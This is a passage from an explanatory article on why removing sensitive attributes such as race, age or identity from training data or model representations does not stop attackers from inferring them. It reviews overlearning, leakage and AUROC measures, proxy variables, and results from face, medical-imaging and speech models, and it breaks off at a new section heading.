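# Why removing sensitive attributes from training data does not stop models from learning and leaking them

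## What does it mean to remove a sensitive attribute, and how is leakage measured?

A sensitive attribute is a property of a person or a record, such as race, age or identity, that the holder of the data wants to keep others from learning or inferring. People who train machine learning models on personal data often try to protect such attributes by removing them, or the material that carries them, from the data or the model. They then treat what is left as safe to use or publish. Developers of language models similarly try to keep out dangerous knowledge, for example by leaving texts about bioweapons out of the training set.

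After someone removes a sensitive attribute, the rest of the data usually still carries it. A CV with no gender field still has a first name, which can indicate gender. A browsing history can also reveal gender through a combination of visits, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out. Researchers call these remaining features proxies, meaning that they are statistically associated with the removed attribute. A claim that removal works or fails therefore needs to specify what was removed and who is trying to recover it.

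### A model in two parts

Most of the experiments concern supervised models, which learn from examples labeled with the right answer. In the running example used here, from *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small neural network to predict gender from UTKFace, a set of over 23,000 face photographs labeled with age, gender and race. The photograph is the input *x*, gender is the task label *y*, and race is the sensitive attribute *s*.

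The network has two parts. An encoder *E* turns the photograph *x* into a list of numbers *z* = *E*(*x*), called a representation (or, in many papers, an embedding). A classifier *C* then predicts the task label, here gender, from *z*, so the whole model is *C*(*E*(*x*)). The encoder takes in 7,500 numbers, three colour values for each of 50 × 50 pixels, and its last layer outputs 64. Training adjusts both parts until the gender predictions are good, using an objective that does not include race.

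The finished classifier gets gender right for about 90% of faces it has not seen before, but that figure doesn't measure what it has learned about race. *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, an earlier short paper by Shmatikov and Song, explains that test accuracy measures whether a model has learned its task, but not what else it has learned. When they plotted the inner layers of another gender classifier, they found that the lower layers had separated the faces by race, an effect they later named overlearning.

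This matters because representations are sent to others in place of the original data. Some services split a model so that a phone runs the encoder and a remote server runs the classifier, to avoid sending the photograph itself. Hospitals have begun to share representations of medical images instead of the images, partly because the representations are smaller and partly because they look less revealing.

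### Six kinds of removal

The oldest method is to delete the attribute's column from the data. For example, a lender drops the race field and trains on the rest. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) calls deletion for the sake of fairness "fairness through blindness" and warns that other data can encode the same attribute redundantly. In the face example, deletion is already in effect because the gender classifier never receives the race labels, so whatever it reveals about race comes from the pictures.

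Censoring happens during training. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), Edwards and Storkey added an adversary to the model, a second network trained to predict *s* from *z*. The encoder is trained to make the adversary fail while keeping the information the classifier needs. If this works, the face model's representation can be used to predict gender but not race. The developer still needs race labels to train the adversary.

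Concept erasure changes a trained model's representations without changing the model itself. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that wants to release representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, without disclosing which patients have a chest tube. Before release, the hospital applies one fixed formula to every representation. LEACE, the formula in the paper's main comparison, makes the average representation of patients with a tube equal to the average for those without.

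In instance encoding, the data holder scrambles each training example so that a model can still learn from the set while the originals stay hidden. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng et al., 2020) studies both the general approach and InstaHide, a scheme that blends several images and then randomly flips the signs of pixel values.

Text has no column to drop, because a name or a diagnosis can appear anywhere in it. Scrubbing finds and masks identifying details, after which hospitals or companies may share the text with researchers. Data filtering removes whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) flagged documents with two or more terms from a list of words linked to biological threats, and their stricter filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. They wanted to remove knowledge of a subject rather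 than a person's attribute, so "leakage" in that case means that someone can still get the knowledge out of the model.

### What an attacker can see and what an attacker wants

Security researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the system. In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) find these labels too coarse in *SoK*, their survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. "Black-box" can describe a service that returns one word or one that returns a detailed numerical account of how each input feature affected the result. For removal, it is more useful to classify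 attackers by what they hold: outputs, representations, the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), or the sanitised data.

Attackers also have different goals. Someone who intercepts a representation of a face may want to infer the person's race (attribute inference). A competitor may want to infer what share of the training faces were women (dataset property inference). Another attacker may want to reconstruct the original photograph. The table gives the usual pairing for each kind of removal.

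| Removal | What it changes | What the attacker typically holds | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A column of the training data | The model's outputs | One person's attribute |
| Censoring | The encoder, while it trains | Representations of new inputs | One person's attribute |
| Concept erasure | Finished representations | The erased representations, and the attribute for some of the records | The attribute for the other records |
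| Instance encoding | The training examples | The encoded examples | The original records |
| Scrubbing | Names and details in text | The scrubbed text, and a few outside facts about someone | That person's record and what it discloses |
| Data filtering | The set of training documents | The model's parameters | Knowledge of the missing subject |

These goals pose different risks. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses little risk to individuals, because the make-up of a dataset does not disclose any particular person's attribute. That seems right except, as the paper acknowledges, when all the training data comes from one or a few people. But property inference may still matter to an organisation that considers the make-up of its data confidential. Safety against one goal also does not imply safety against another. In *Quantifying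 privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a simple classifier could predict a subject's sex from the representations of five models, none of which was trained to predict sex. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each sex) ranged from 68% to 91% on one dataset. But the models ranked differently on this leak than on how easily an attacker could link scans to the same person.

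Oksuz and colleagues separate leaks about training records from leaks about a live query. The running example is the second kind, since the gender classifier is given a new face that it did not train on. A defence against the first kind does not automatically protect against the second. One such defence is differential privacy, which limits how much a result can depend on any one person's record.

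### Auxiliary data

A list of 64 numbers doesn't show which ones relate to race, so the attacker has to learn that from auxiliary data, meaning the attacker's own labelled examples. In Song and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker collects faces whose race is known, runs each through the encoder, and trains a separate attack model to predict race from the resulting representations. The attack model can then predict a stranger's race from the stranger's representation *z*\*. The attacker never needs the stranger's photograph, or any access to the encoder beyond the ability to run it.

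Researchers have to judge how much auxiliary data to give the attacker, and their choice changes the results. Song and Shmatikov allowed half as many examples as the training set, or roughly 9,000 labelled faces for UTKFace. An individual attacker would probably have fewer, but a company could plausibly have that many. In He and colleagues' hospital example, the attacker could be one of the participating hospitals, whose own clinical records show which of its patients have chest tubes.

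Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, varied how much auxiliary data the attacker had. The attackers had to pick the 100 hospital records most likely to belong to Hispanic patients. With 5,000 auxiliary records, about 60% of the picks were correct for the best attacker who could only query the model, and about 64% for an attacker who could inspect its internals. With 50 records, those figures fell to 33% and 50%, so access to the internals made up for much of the missing data. An audit that gives its attacker few records and no access to the internals may therefore underestimate how much a better-equipped attacker could infer.

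### Why the baseline is a guess and not zero

Suppose an attack on the face model predicts race correctly 43% of the time. The largest racial group makes up 42.5% of the faces, so guessing that group every time would achieve 42.5% accuracy without using the representations. The attack improves on this by half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error on a test set of about 4,600 faces, a fifth of UTKFace.

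Attack accuracy should be compared with this majority-class guess. Song and Shmatikov's attack on the uncensored face model predicted race with 62.18% accuracy against a baseline of 42.52%, so the representation leaked a good deal about race. A low raw accuracy can also hide a serious leak. When they used a gender classifier's representation to identify which of 500 people a face belonged to, the attack was right only 33.65% of the time, but the baseline was 1.42%, which makes this a far worse leak than the race result.

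Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, turn the comparison into a formula. They define leakage as the logarithm, to base 2, of a ratio:

leakage = log₂ (accuracy of the best possible attack ÷ accuracy of the majority-class guess)

Zero means the attacker does no better than guessing, and one means the attacker is right twice as often as guessing would be. For race in the face example, the ratio is 62.18 ÷ 42.52, or 1.46, which gives about 0.55. This is a lower bound, because the measure is defined by the best possible attack and the experiment used one particular neural network.

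Published attacks have not always beaten the majority-class guess. Jayaraman and Evans reran several attacks from the literature, and always guessing the most common value did better than three of them in three out of four settings. For race in census data, the guess was right 78% of the time, while the three attacks were right 65%, 6% and 6% of the time. The majority-class guess is also a lenient baseline because it ignores two ways of inferring the attribute that aren't due to the representation. An attacker may know other facts about the person and infer the attribute from population statistics (imputation), and the task label alone may reveal some of it (fundamental leakage).

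### AUROC

Baselines make accuracy awkward to compare across attributes, since each has its own. Many papers therefore report AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here the attack gives every record a score in place of a verdict, for instance a number for how likely it is that an X-ray comes from a patient with a chest tube. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with a tube gets a higher score than a random patient without one, with ties counting half:

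AUROC = Pr[score with > score without] + ½ Pr[score with = score without]

Suppose two patients with tubes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each patient who has a tube with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with the tube has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1. A score unrelated to tubes gives 0.5 on average, whether tubes are common or rare, because every pair has one patient from each group.

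An overall AUROC of 0.5 does not rule out leakage. He et al. show that it can hide a clear separation within subgroups, such as patients who all have the same diagnosis. The result also depends on the kind of attack. LEACE equalises the groups' average representations. A linear attack scores each record with a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation. If an attacker trains one as well as possible, using a standard objective such as logistic loss and the same data the hospital used to fit LEACE, it gives every record the same score, so its AUROC on that data must be exactly 0.5. Other weighted sums can still rank one group above the other more often than not, because equal averages do not prevent this. A nonlinear attack on the same representations may also succeed.

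### Two versions of the claim

"Removal does not work" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that deleting, censoring or scrubbing an attribute does not guarantee that an attacker cannot recover it. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) takes this position on text. It accepts that sanitising text can reduce the risk to some unknown extent, but argues that no one can claim that it preserves privacy.

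The strongest version of the claim is that removal cannot work because a useful model must carry the attribute. Song and Shmatikov come close to this when they write that overlearning "may be intrinsic", and that there may be no set of features that reveals the gender of a face without its race or identity. Their abstract drops the "may" for some tasks. Stadler and colleagues object that this conclusion rests on experiments with a single task, a single attribute and a few censoring techniques. This slightly understates the evidence, since the paper covers seven datasets, but each has only one task and one attribute, and no number of failed defences can show that every defence must fail. Stadler and colleagues instead prove that, under certain conditions, a useful representation must leak *some* attribute beyond the task label. The proof does not apply, for instance, where the input fully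 determines the task label, and it does not show that the leaked attribute must be race or any other attribute chosen in advance.

The two forms also need different evidence. A single successful attack shows that a given method offers no guarantee. A failed attack shows much less, and Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a good result on their own test of scrubbed text does not certify safety against every attack. One real success for removal would refute the strong form as a general claim.

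Some attempts at removal may have succeeded. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an attempt to erase gender from representations of short professional biographies. Three further types of attack, all able to detect nonlinear patterns, then predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority class. The representations still predicted a person's profession with 73% to 75% accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat texts, although they could still use such information when it was in the prompt. A stronger attack might still recover gender in the first case, but both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that removal is bound to fail.

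## How does a model learn an attribute that nobody asked it to learn?

Song and Shmatikov call it overlearning when a model trained on a simple task also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of that task. Researchers already knew that a network trained to sort images into broad categories can often distinguish the narrower categories within them. Song and Shmatikov claimed that models also learn private attributes unrelated to the labels, and they showed two ways to exploit this.

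### Reading attributes from the last layer

In the simpler attack, described earlier, the attacker trains an attack model on representations of auxiliary examples and applies it to an intercepted representation. The auxiliary examples need not come from the same dataset as the intercepted input. Song and Shmatikov's attack model was a network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units.

They took *z* from the last layer before the classifier. In the face example, that layer only needs to distinguish two genders, so one might expect it to retain little other information. The table gives their results in percent, except for the last column, which shows leakage calculated with the formula of Stadler and colleagues.

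| Dataset | Task | Sensitive attribute | Task accuracy | Majority-class guess | Attack accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (23,000 faces) | Gender | Race | 90.38 | 42.52 | 62.18 | 0.55 |
| FaceScrub (74,000 photos of 500 people) | Gender | Identity | 98.77 | 1.42 | 33.65 | 4.57 |
| Places365 (73,000 photos) | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene, out of 365 | 91.41 | 1.37 | 31.03 | 4.50 |
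| Twitter (46,000 tweets by 151 users) | Author's age | Author's identity | 76.22 | 6.93 | 38.46 | 2.47 |
| Yelp (39,000 reviews by 137 users) | Review score | Author's identity | 57.81 | 15.88 | 33.09 | 1.06 |
| PIPA (60,000 photos of 2,000 people) | Identity of a face | Whether two faces come from the same photo | 77.34 | 68.50 | 87.95 | 0.36 |

The attack beat the majority-class guess on all six datasets and on a seventh, of medical records with the ages deleted. The majority-class accuracy for Places365 looks too high, since 365 equally common scenes would give 0.27%, but a lower figure would make the measured leak larger.

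Perhaps the attribute simply follows from the task label. Against this, Song and Shmatikov report Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categorical variables:

V = √(χ² ÷ (*n*(*k* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of examples, *k* is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the variables were independent. V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). The reported values range from 0.033 for Yelp to 0.149 for the medical records. For gender and race in UTKFace, V is 0.035, so knowing a face's gender barely helps in guessing its race.

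Some of the other values are hard to accept. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines gender and the formula gives exactly 1, but Song and Shmatikov report 0.044. The same problem arises in the scene dataset, where scene type determines whether a place is indoors, and in the tweet dataset, where each author has one age label. In these three datasets the attribute is a coarser version of the task label, and the paper's own definition of overlearning excludes such attributes.

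The model still leaks more about identity than gender alone would reveal. Knowing someone's gender can at most double the success rate of the best guess at their identity, from 1.42% to 2.84%, but the attack reached 33.65%. Race is still the better example of overlearning in the strict sense, because it is nearly independent of the task.

### Training on faces of one race

Song and Shmatikov then trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and ran the attack on test faces of four races. The attack inferred race with 61.95% accuracy from the classifier trained on White faces, 61.99% from the one trained on Black faces, 60.85% from the one trained on Asian faces and 60.81% from the one trained on Indian faces, compared with 62.18% from the classifier trained on all races. If the test left out UTKFace's fifth category, "Other", the right baseline is a few points above 42.52%,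 still far below 60%.

The attacker needs labelled faces of every race, but the encoder evidently does not need to have been trained on faces of every race. The features that separate the races in its representation must be ones that it also computes for faces within one race.

This is a problem for censoring, because every censoring method that Song and Shmatikov knew of requires a list of attributes to hide and training examples that vary in them. If all the faces are White, the adversary that censoring relies on can predict "White" every time without using *z*, so the encoder receives no signal about what to change. A developer who thinks of race in advance can add faces of other races, but can't list an attribute that nobody has thought of. An attacker may choose such an attribute after the model is finished.

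### Re-purposing the model

An attacker who obtains the model itself can retrain it to predict the sensitive attribute directly from a new photograph. Song and Shmatikov kept the trained convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, and added new layers on top. They then trained this model to predict the attribute, using only 2% to 10% as much data as the original set. For UTKFace, 2% is a few hundred faces. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch on the same small sample. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attacker gained by starting from the existing model.

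| Dataset | 2% of the data | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | −0.57 | 0.22 | −1.21 | −0.99 | 0.35 |
| UTKFace | 4.72 | 2.70 | 2.83 | 0.25 | 2.24 |
| FaceScrub | 7.01 | 15.07 | 7.02 | 11.80 | 9.43 |
| Places365 | 4.42 | 2.14 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 2.86 |
| Twitter | 12.99 | 10.87 | 10.51 | 9.57 | 7.30 |
| Yelp | 5.57 | 3.60 | 8.45 | 0.33 | 2.10 |
| PIPA | 1.33 | 2.41 | 6.50 | 4.93 | 5.89 |

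The re-purposed models did better in 32 of 35 comparisons, although Song and Shmatikov write that they always do. The three small losses were all on the medical records, where re-purposing gave no benefit on average. The table has no error bars, so gains as small as 0.25 points may be noise, but the gains for FaceScrub and Twitter are large enough to matter. *Probe-Me-Not* (2024) reports a similar result from later experiments, in which an attacker got higher accuracy on a prohibited task by using an ordinary pretrained encoder than by training from scratch.

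Song and Shmatikov argue from this that regulators should control how people use models rather than what models learn, because nobody can list every way someone might later use a trained model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to disclose every purpose for which they collect personal data.

### Where the attribute comes from

If a gender classifier gives a head start on recognising individuals, the two tasks probably share features. To check, Song and Shmatikov trained one model to predict gender and another to predict the sensitive attribute, and compared them layer by layer. Their measure was linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

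CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² ÷ (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

*X* and *Y* hold the outputs of two layers for the same images, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when both layers arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated.

The lower layers of the two models became very similar early in training. On FaceScrub even the higher layers resembled each other, which fits the large identity leak there. Lower layers typically respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which help with almost any task on faces.

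Once race information is in the network, it survives to the last layer partly because ordinary training does not penalise information the classifier doesn't use. The classifier is usually a single linear layer. In that case, its choice between two genders depends only on one weighted sum of the 64 numbers in *z*. Changing *z* in the 63 independent directions that don't affect this sum leaves the prediction and the training loss the same, so nothing in the loss pushes race information out of those directions.

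*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested models that predict a set of human-named concepts as a step toward predicting a final label. Several kinds retained details irrelevant to the task, and only the kind explicitly penalized for this consistently removed them. Strengthening the penalty gradually lowered accuracy in predicting the concepts.

Song and Shmatikov conjecture that variety within a class also plays a part. Earlier theory suggested that networks find simple solutions when each class contains few distinct kinds of example. The class "female" in a face dataset contains hundreds of different women, so the network may have to develop general features to cover them all, and general features also serve other tasks. Song and Shmatikov tested this by training one gender classifier on images of 50 people and another on the same number of images of 500 people.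 The second classifier ended up further from its random starting point.

This is weak evidence, because distance from the starting point shows that training changed the representation more, but not that the extra change encodes race or identity. A direct test would be to run the attack on both classifiers and check whether the one trained on 50 people leaks less.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) give better evidence in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that fine detail can survive coarse labels. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, into five and trained a network on the merged labels. By the end of training, pictures with the same merged label had almost identical last-layer representations. Yet when the researchers clustered the small differences that remained, without using any labels, they recovered the original ten classes.

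However, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, a network trained on coarse labels learns the features of subclasses so weakly that it can barely detect them. The two findings are compatible if the weak traces remain readable, because an attack model can amplify a tiny but consistent difference.

### A larger network that did not leak race

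Song and Shmatikov's face classifier was small, with three convolutional layers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, He and Zhang (2021) repeated the race attack on a larger gender classifier trained on UTKFace, using ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network. The attack failed. The classifier predicted gender with 87.5% accuracy, but the attack inferred race with 42.2% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common race. However, their classifiers of indoor and outdoor scenes did leak the type of scene.

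It is not clear why the race result disappeared. He and Zhang trained the classifier on only a quarter of the faces, then trained the attack on representations of those same faces. Yang and colleagues describe how a network that fits its training faces very closely can make their representations unusually uniform. An attack that learns from those representations may do badly on new faces.

He and Zhang also plotted the representations in two dimensions and found the races mixed together, but such plots can mislead. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), plots showed no clear pattern by race and a simple linear attack failed on some models, yet a small neural network could still predict race from their representations. But He and Zhang's attack was already a small neural network, so their negative result deserves some weight. It shows at least that a standard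 attack cannot always predict race from the representation a gender classifier learns from faces.

The same attack succeeded against models that had learned by a different method. Contrastive learning needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and trains the encoder to place the copies close together and copies of other pictures far away. For copies *i* and *j* of one picture, the loss is

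ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ) ÷ τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers), τ is a constant, and *k* runs over all the copies in the batch except *i*. Minimising it means telling each picture from every other one, so anything that distinguishes one face from another is useful, including features associated with race. From a contrastive ResNet-18 the attack inferred race with 70.1% accuracy, although the model was slightly worse at gender, at 85.8%. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the contrastive model had also trained on a large separate set of unlabelled pictures.

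### Foundation models

Many foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for a range of later uses, learn by contrastive or other label-free methods. He and Zhang's result suggests they should leak more than small classifiers, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 found leaks in most places they looked.

*Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (October 2026) found that sex also leaked from all five encoders on a second, smaller set of scans, MIRIAD, which has 69 subjects. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex ranged from 69.5% to 95.5%, where chance is 50%. None of the encoders had trained on either set.

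The subject of an encoder's training images did not alone determine how much it leaked. DINO-ViT, trained on everyday photographs, leaked sex at 87.2%, while AnatCL, trained on brain scans, leaked the least. SAM-Med3D comes closest to Song and Shmatikov's setting because it learned a single supervised task, outlining structures in medical images. It leaked sex at 88.5% on MIRIAD and 86.3% on OASIS-2, the larger set, which has 150 subjects. The five encoders differ in design, training data and preprocessing at once, so the study cannot show which of these matters.

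The representations also contained information that could help identify people. With AnatCL, the scan in OASIS-2 most similar to a given scan came from the same person 92% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a random guess. With SAM-Med3D, the figure was 14%. Comparing scans by fifteen standard anatomical measurements instead of a learned representation gave 75%, so the shape of the brain accounts for much of what identifies a person.

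In other medical images, sex is again the easiest attribute to read and race tends to be the hardest. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports linear attacks on three encoders of chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients. Averaged over organs, AUROC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race, but results varied widely between organs. For sex, AUROC was 0.97 in stomach tissue and 0.59 in the pancreas.

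Diagnosis could explain some of this, because some diseases are more common in some groups than in others. In breast tissue, patients aged 20 to 34 made up 30% of a cluster of benign tumours called fibroadenomas but only 10% of all cases. But when Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, AUROC fell by just 0.01 for sex and race and 0.02 for age. The rest may come from the tissue itself, or from differences in who gets a biopsy and which part of the body it is taken from.

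Speech models carry similar information. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) covers three encoders, including the one in OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. Sex or gender was readable with a macro-F1 (a score that gives each class equal weight) of 0.92 to 0.94, where chance is 0.50. Accent scored 0.54 to 0.70, where chance is 0.19. In Whisper, the best layer was the ninth for gender, the thirteenth for age and the seventeenth for accent, so an audit of one layer can miss information that is readable in another. Even encoders for general sounds leak information about who is speaking. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an attacker with one two-second clip of each of five speakers could use any of four such encoders to tell the speakers apart better than chance.

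The leak can also be small. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, to summarize hospital notes. The prompts had no field for race. A linear attack on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt identified the patient's race, out of five equally common groups, about 23% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from random guessing. When the attack used the average of the states across the whole prompt, it was right about 32% of the time. A hospital that stores the average therefore exposes more than one that stores the final state, even though both come from the same model and notes.

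### Learned, or only passed on?

These attacks show that someone can recover an attribute from a representation, but not that training put it there. Comparing an attack's accuracy with that of a majority-class guess doesn't test this, because an untrained network with random weights also passes on much of the information in its input.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a drug-design model, uses an untrained network as a control. A linear attack predicted how drug-like a molecule was almost equally well from the trained network (a score of 0.586) and the untrained one (0.581). The two networks' scores differed by no more than 0.036 for any property tested, although only the trained network could generate good molecules.

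Simple features of the input can also serve as a control. Earlier researchers predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal states of a Llama-2 chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that counts of short words and letter sequences, used without a language model, do about as well, at 92% to 98%. The chat model may still form such a representation, but those accuracies don't show that it does.

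The same doubt applies to Song and Shmatikov's one-race experiment. A classifier that has seen only White faces may leak race because it learned general facial features, or because most networks with that architecture would preserve skin tone even without training. The difference doesn't matter to someone whose race leaks, but it matters to the developer, because if an untrained encoder leaks just as much, choosing a training task that seems less related to race will not help.

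An attribute that can be read from a model also need not affect its predictions. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tested medical image models on eye diseases and found that the amount of demographic information in a model did not predict how much its diagnoses depended on that information. On one dataset, the general-purpose encoder DINOv2 carried less information about age than RETFound, a model specialised in eye images, yet DINOv2's diagnoses worsened the most when the researchers erased age. On another dataset, DINOv2's diagnoses worsened the least.

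When a model learns a sensitive attribute, it does not necessarily become easier for an attacker to tell whether a patient's X-ray was in the training set. Askari and Golnari tested for this association across 72 combinations of attribute, encoder and training run on one chest X-ray dataset, and it was statistically equivalent to zero in every one. Membership was easier to detect for patients with unusual findings and for those whose images resembled few others.

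## Does deleting the attribute from the training data hide it?

A table of records can reveal a deleted column because other columns may act as proxies for it, just as a gender classifier can leak race without receiving race labels. One strong proxy, such as a first name, is easy to spot and delete too. Many weak proxies are a bigger problem because a model or an attacker can combine them.

### How weak proxies add up

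Suppose a sensitive attribute has two equally common values, and each of five other features points to the right value for 70% of people. Anyone who relies on one feature is wrong 30% of the time. If the features err independently of one another, a majority vote among them is right whenever at least three are right:

Pr[at least 3 of 5] = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four features out of five, respectively. The vote recovers the deleted attribute for 83.7% of people. If the data holder also deletes two of the five features, a vote among the other three is still right 78.4% of the time. A vote among eleven such features would be right 92.2% of the time.

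These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. Someone's postcode, school district and nearest supermarket tend to give wrong predictions for the same people, so a vote among them is little more accurate than the postcode alone. How much an attacker can recover depends on how many different proxies remain and how strong each one is.

*Fairness Through Awareness* described this problem early and called it redundant encoding. Dwork and her co-authors argued that months or years of online activity can carry membership in a demographic group "holographically", spread through the whole history. They wrote that deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted this from the sexual preferences of his male friends. He can't delete this proxy because it is in other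 people's profiles. They added that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised it.

### Age and income in records that omit them

One of the seven datasets that Song and Shmatikov used is a direct test of deletion because age was removed from it. It contains the medical records of over 55,000 patients, reduced to 112 yes-or-no features. They trained a small network to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, an estimate of the risk of death, was above zero. They then tried to infer from the network's representations which of nine age bands each patient belonged to. The attack was right 32.52% of the time, compared with 16.00% for always guessing the most common band.

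The task label can explain only a small part of the attack's success. If the reported association between the label and the age band is right (a Cramér's V of 0.149), knowing the label could raise the accuracy of the best guess from 16% to at most about 20%. The rest must come from other features of the medical record. Still, the attack placed two in three patients in the wrong band, so deleting the age column did make age harder to determine.

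Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, report much stronger recovery from models that have no task label at all. They used self-organising maps, which arrange a large number of prototype records on a square grid. During training, each real record *x* pulls the prototype closest to it, and that prototype's neighbours on the grid, toward itself:

*w*ⱼ ← *w*ⱼ + α *h*(*j*, *j*\*) (*x* − *w*ⱼ)

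Here *w*ⱼ is prototype *j*, *j*\* is the closest prototype, α sets the size of the step, and *h* shrinks with distance on the grid. Neighbouring prototypes therefore end up similar. After training, three numbers represent each record: the two grid coordinates of its closest prototype and its distance from that prototype.

The researchers withheld age and trained a separate map for each of five countries on answers to 22 World Values Survey questions about ethics and morals. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, between age and the third number, the distance, ranged from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. For US census records, they first deleted every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute was above 0.3. When they withheld age, the strongest remaining proxy had a correlation of 0.27 with it, yet the distance had a Spearman correlation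 of 0.83 with age. When they withheld income, the distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with income.

These results are hard to take at face value. Bingham and colleagues compared them with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data. The weighted sum of PCA components that best matched age reached only 0.44 for Canada and 0.36 for census age, even though they used people's ages to choose the weights. The gap could be real, because a distance can capture nonlinear patterns that a weighted sum misses. But the main comparisons don't include a nonlinear model trained with age labels, which would show how much information about age the answers contain. The conference version, *SOMnibus*, compared age with one component at a time, so PCA typically scored below 0.23 and the gap looked even wider.

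The PCA results also show that combining weak proxies does not always reveal much more than the best one alone. On the census data, the best weighted sum of columns had an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.28 with age, barely above the 0.27 of the best single column. By that measure, deleting age and its strong proxies mostly hid age.

### Race in medical images

Chest X-rays do not record a patient's race, and radiologists have generally believed that they cannot infer it from the images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. They also worked on images from hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

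The researchers then looked for the proxy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. For mammograms, breast density combined with age also reached 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Some information about race remained even when they shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels.

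A hospital can't make its X-rays safe by cropping out one region or deleting a known proxy, because Gichoya and colleagues found no single region or proxy that accounted for the result. However, their networks were trained on race labels, so the experiment shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find disease will learn it. The linear attacks by Askari and Golnari, described earlier, got less information about race out of X-ray encoders.

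*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from confounders, meaning other patient characteristics that are more common in some racial groups than in others. If so, these characteristics are ordinary proxies for race, and how well a model predicts race will depend on which patients a hospital treats.

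### Inferring the make-up of a whole dataset

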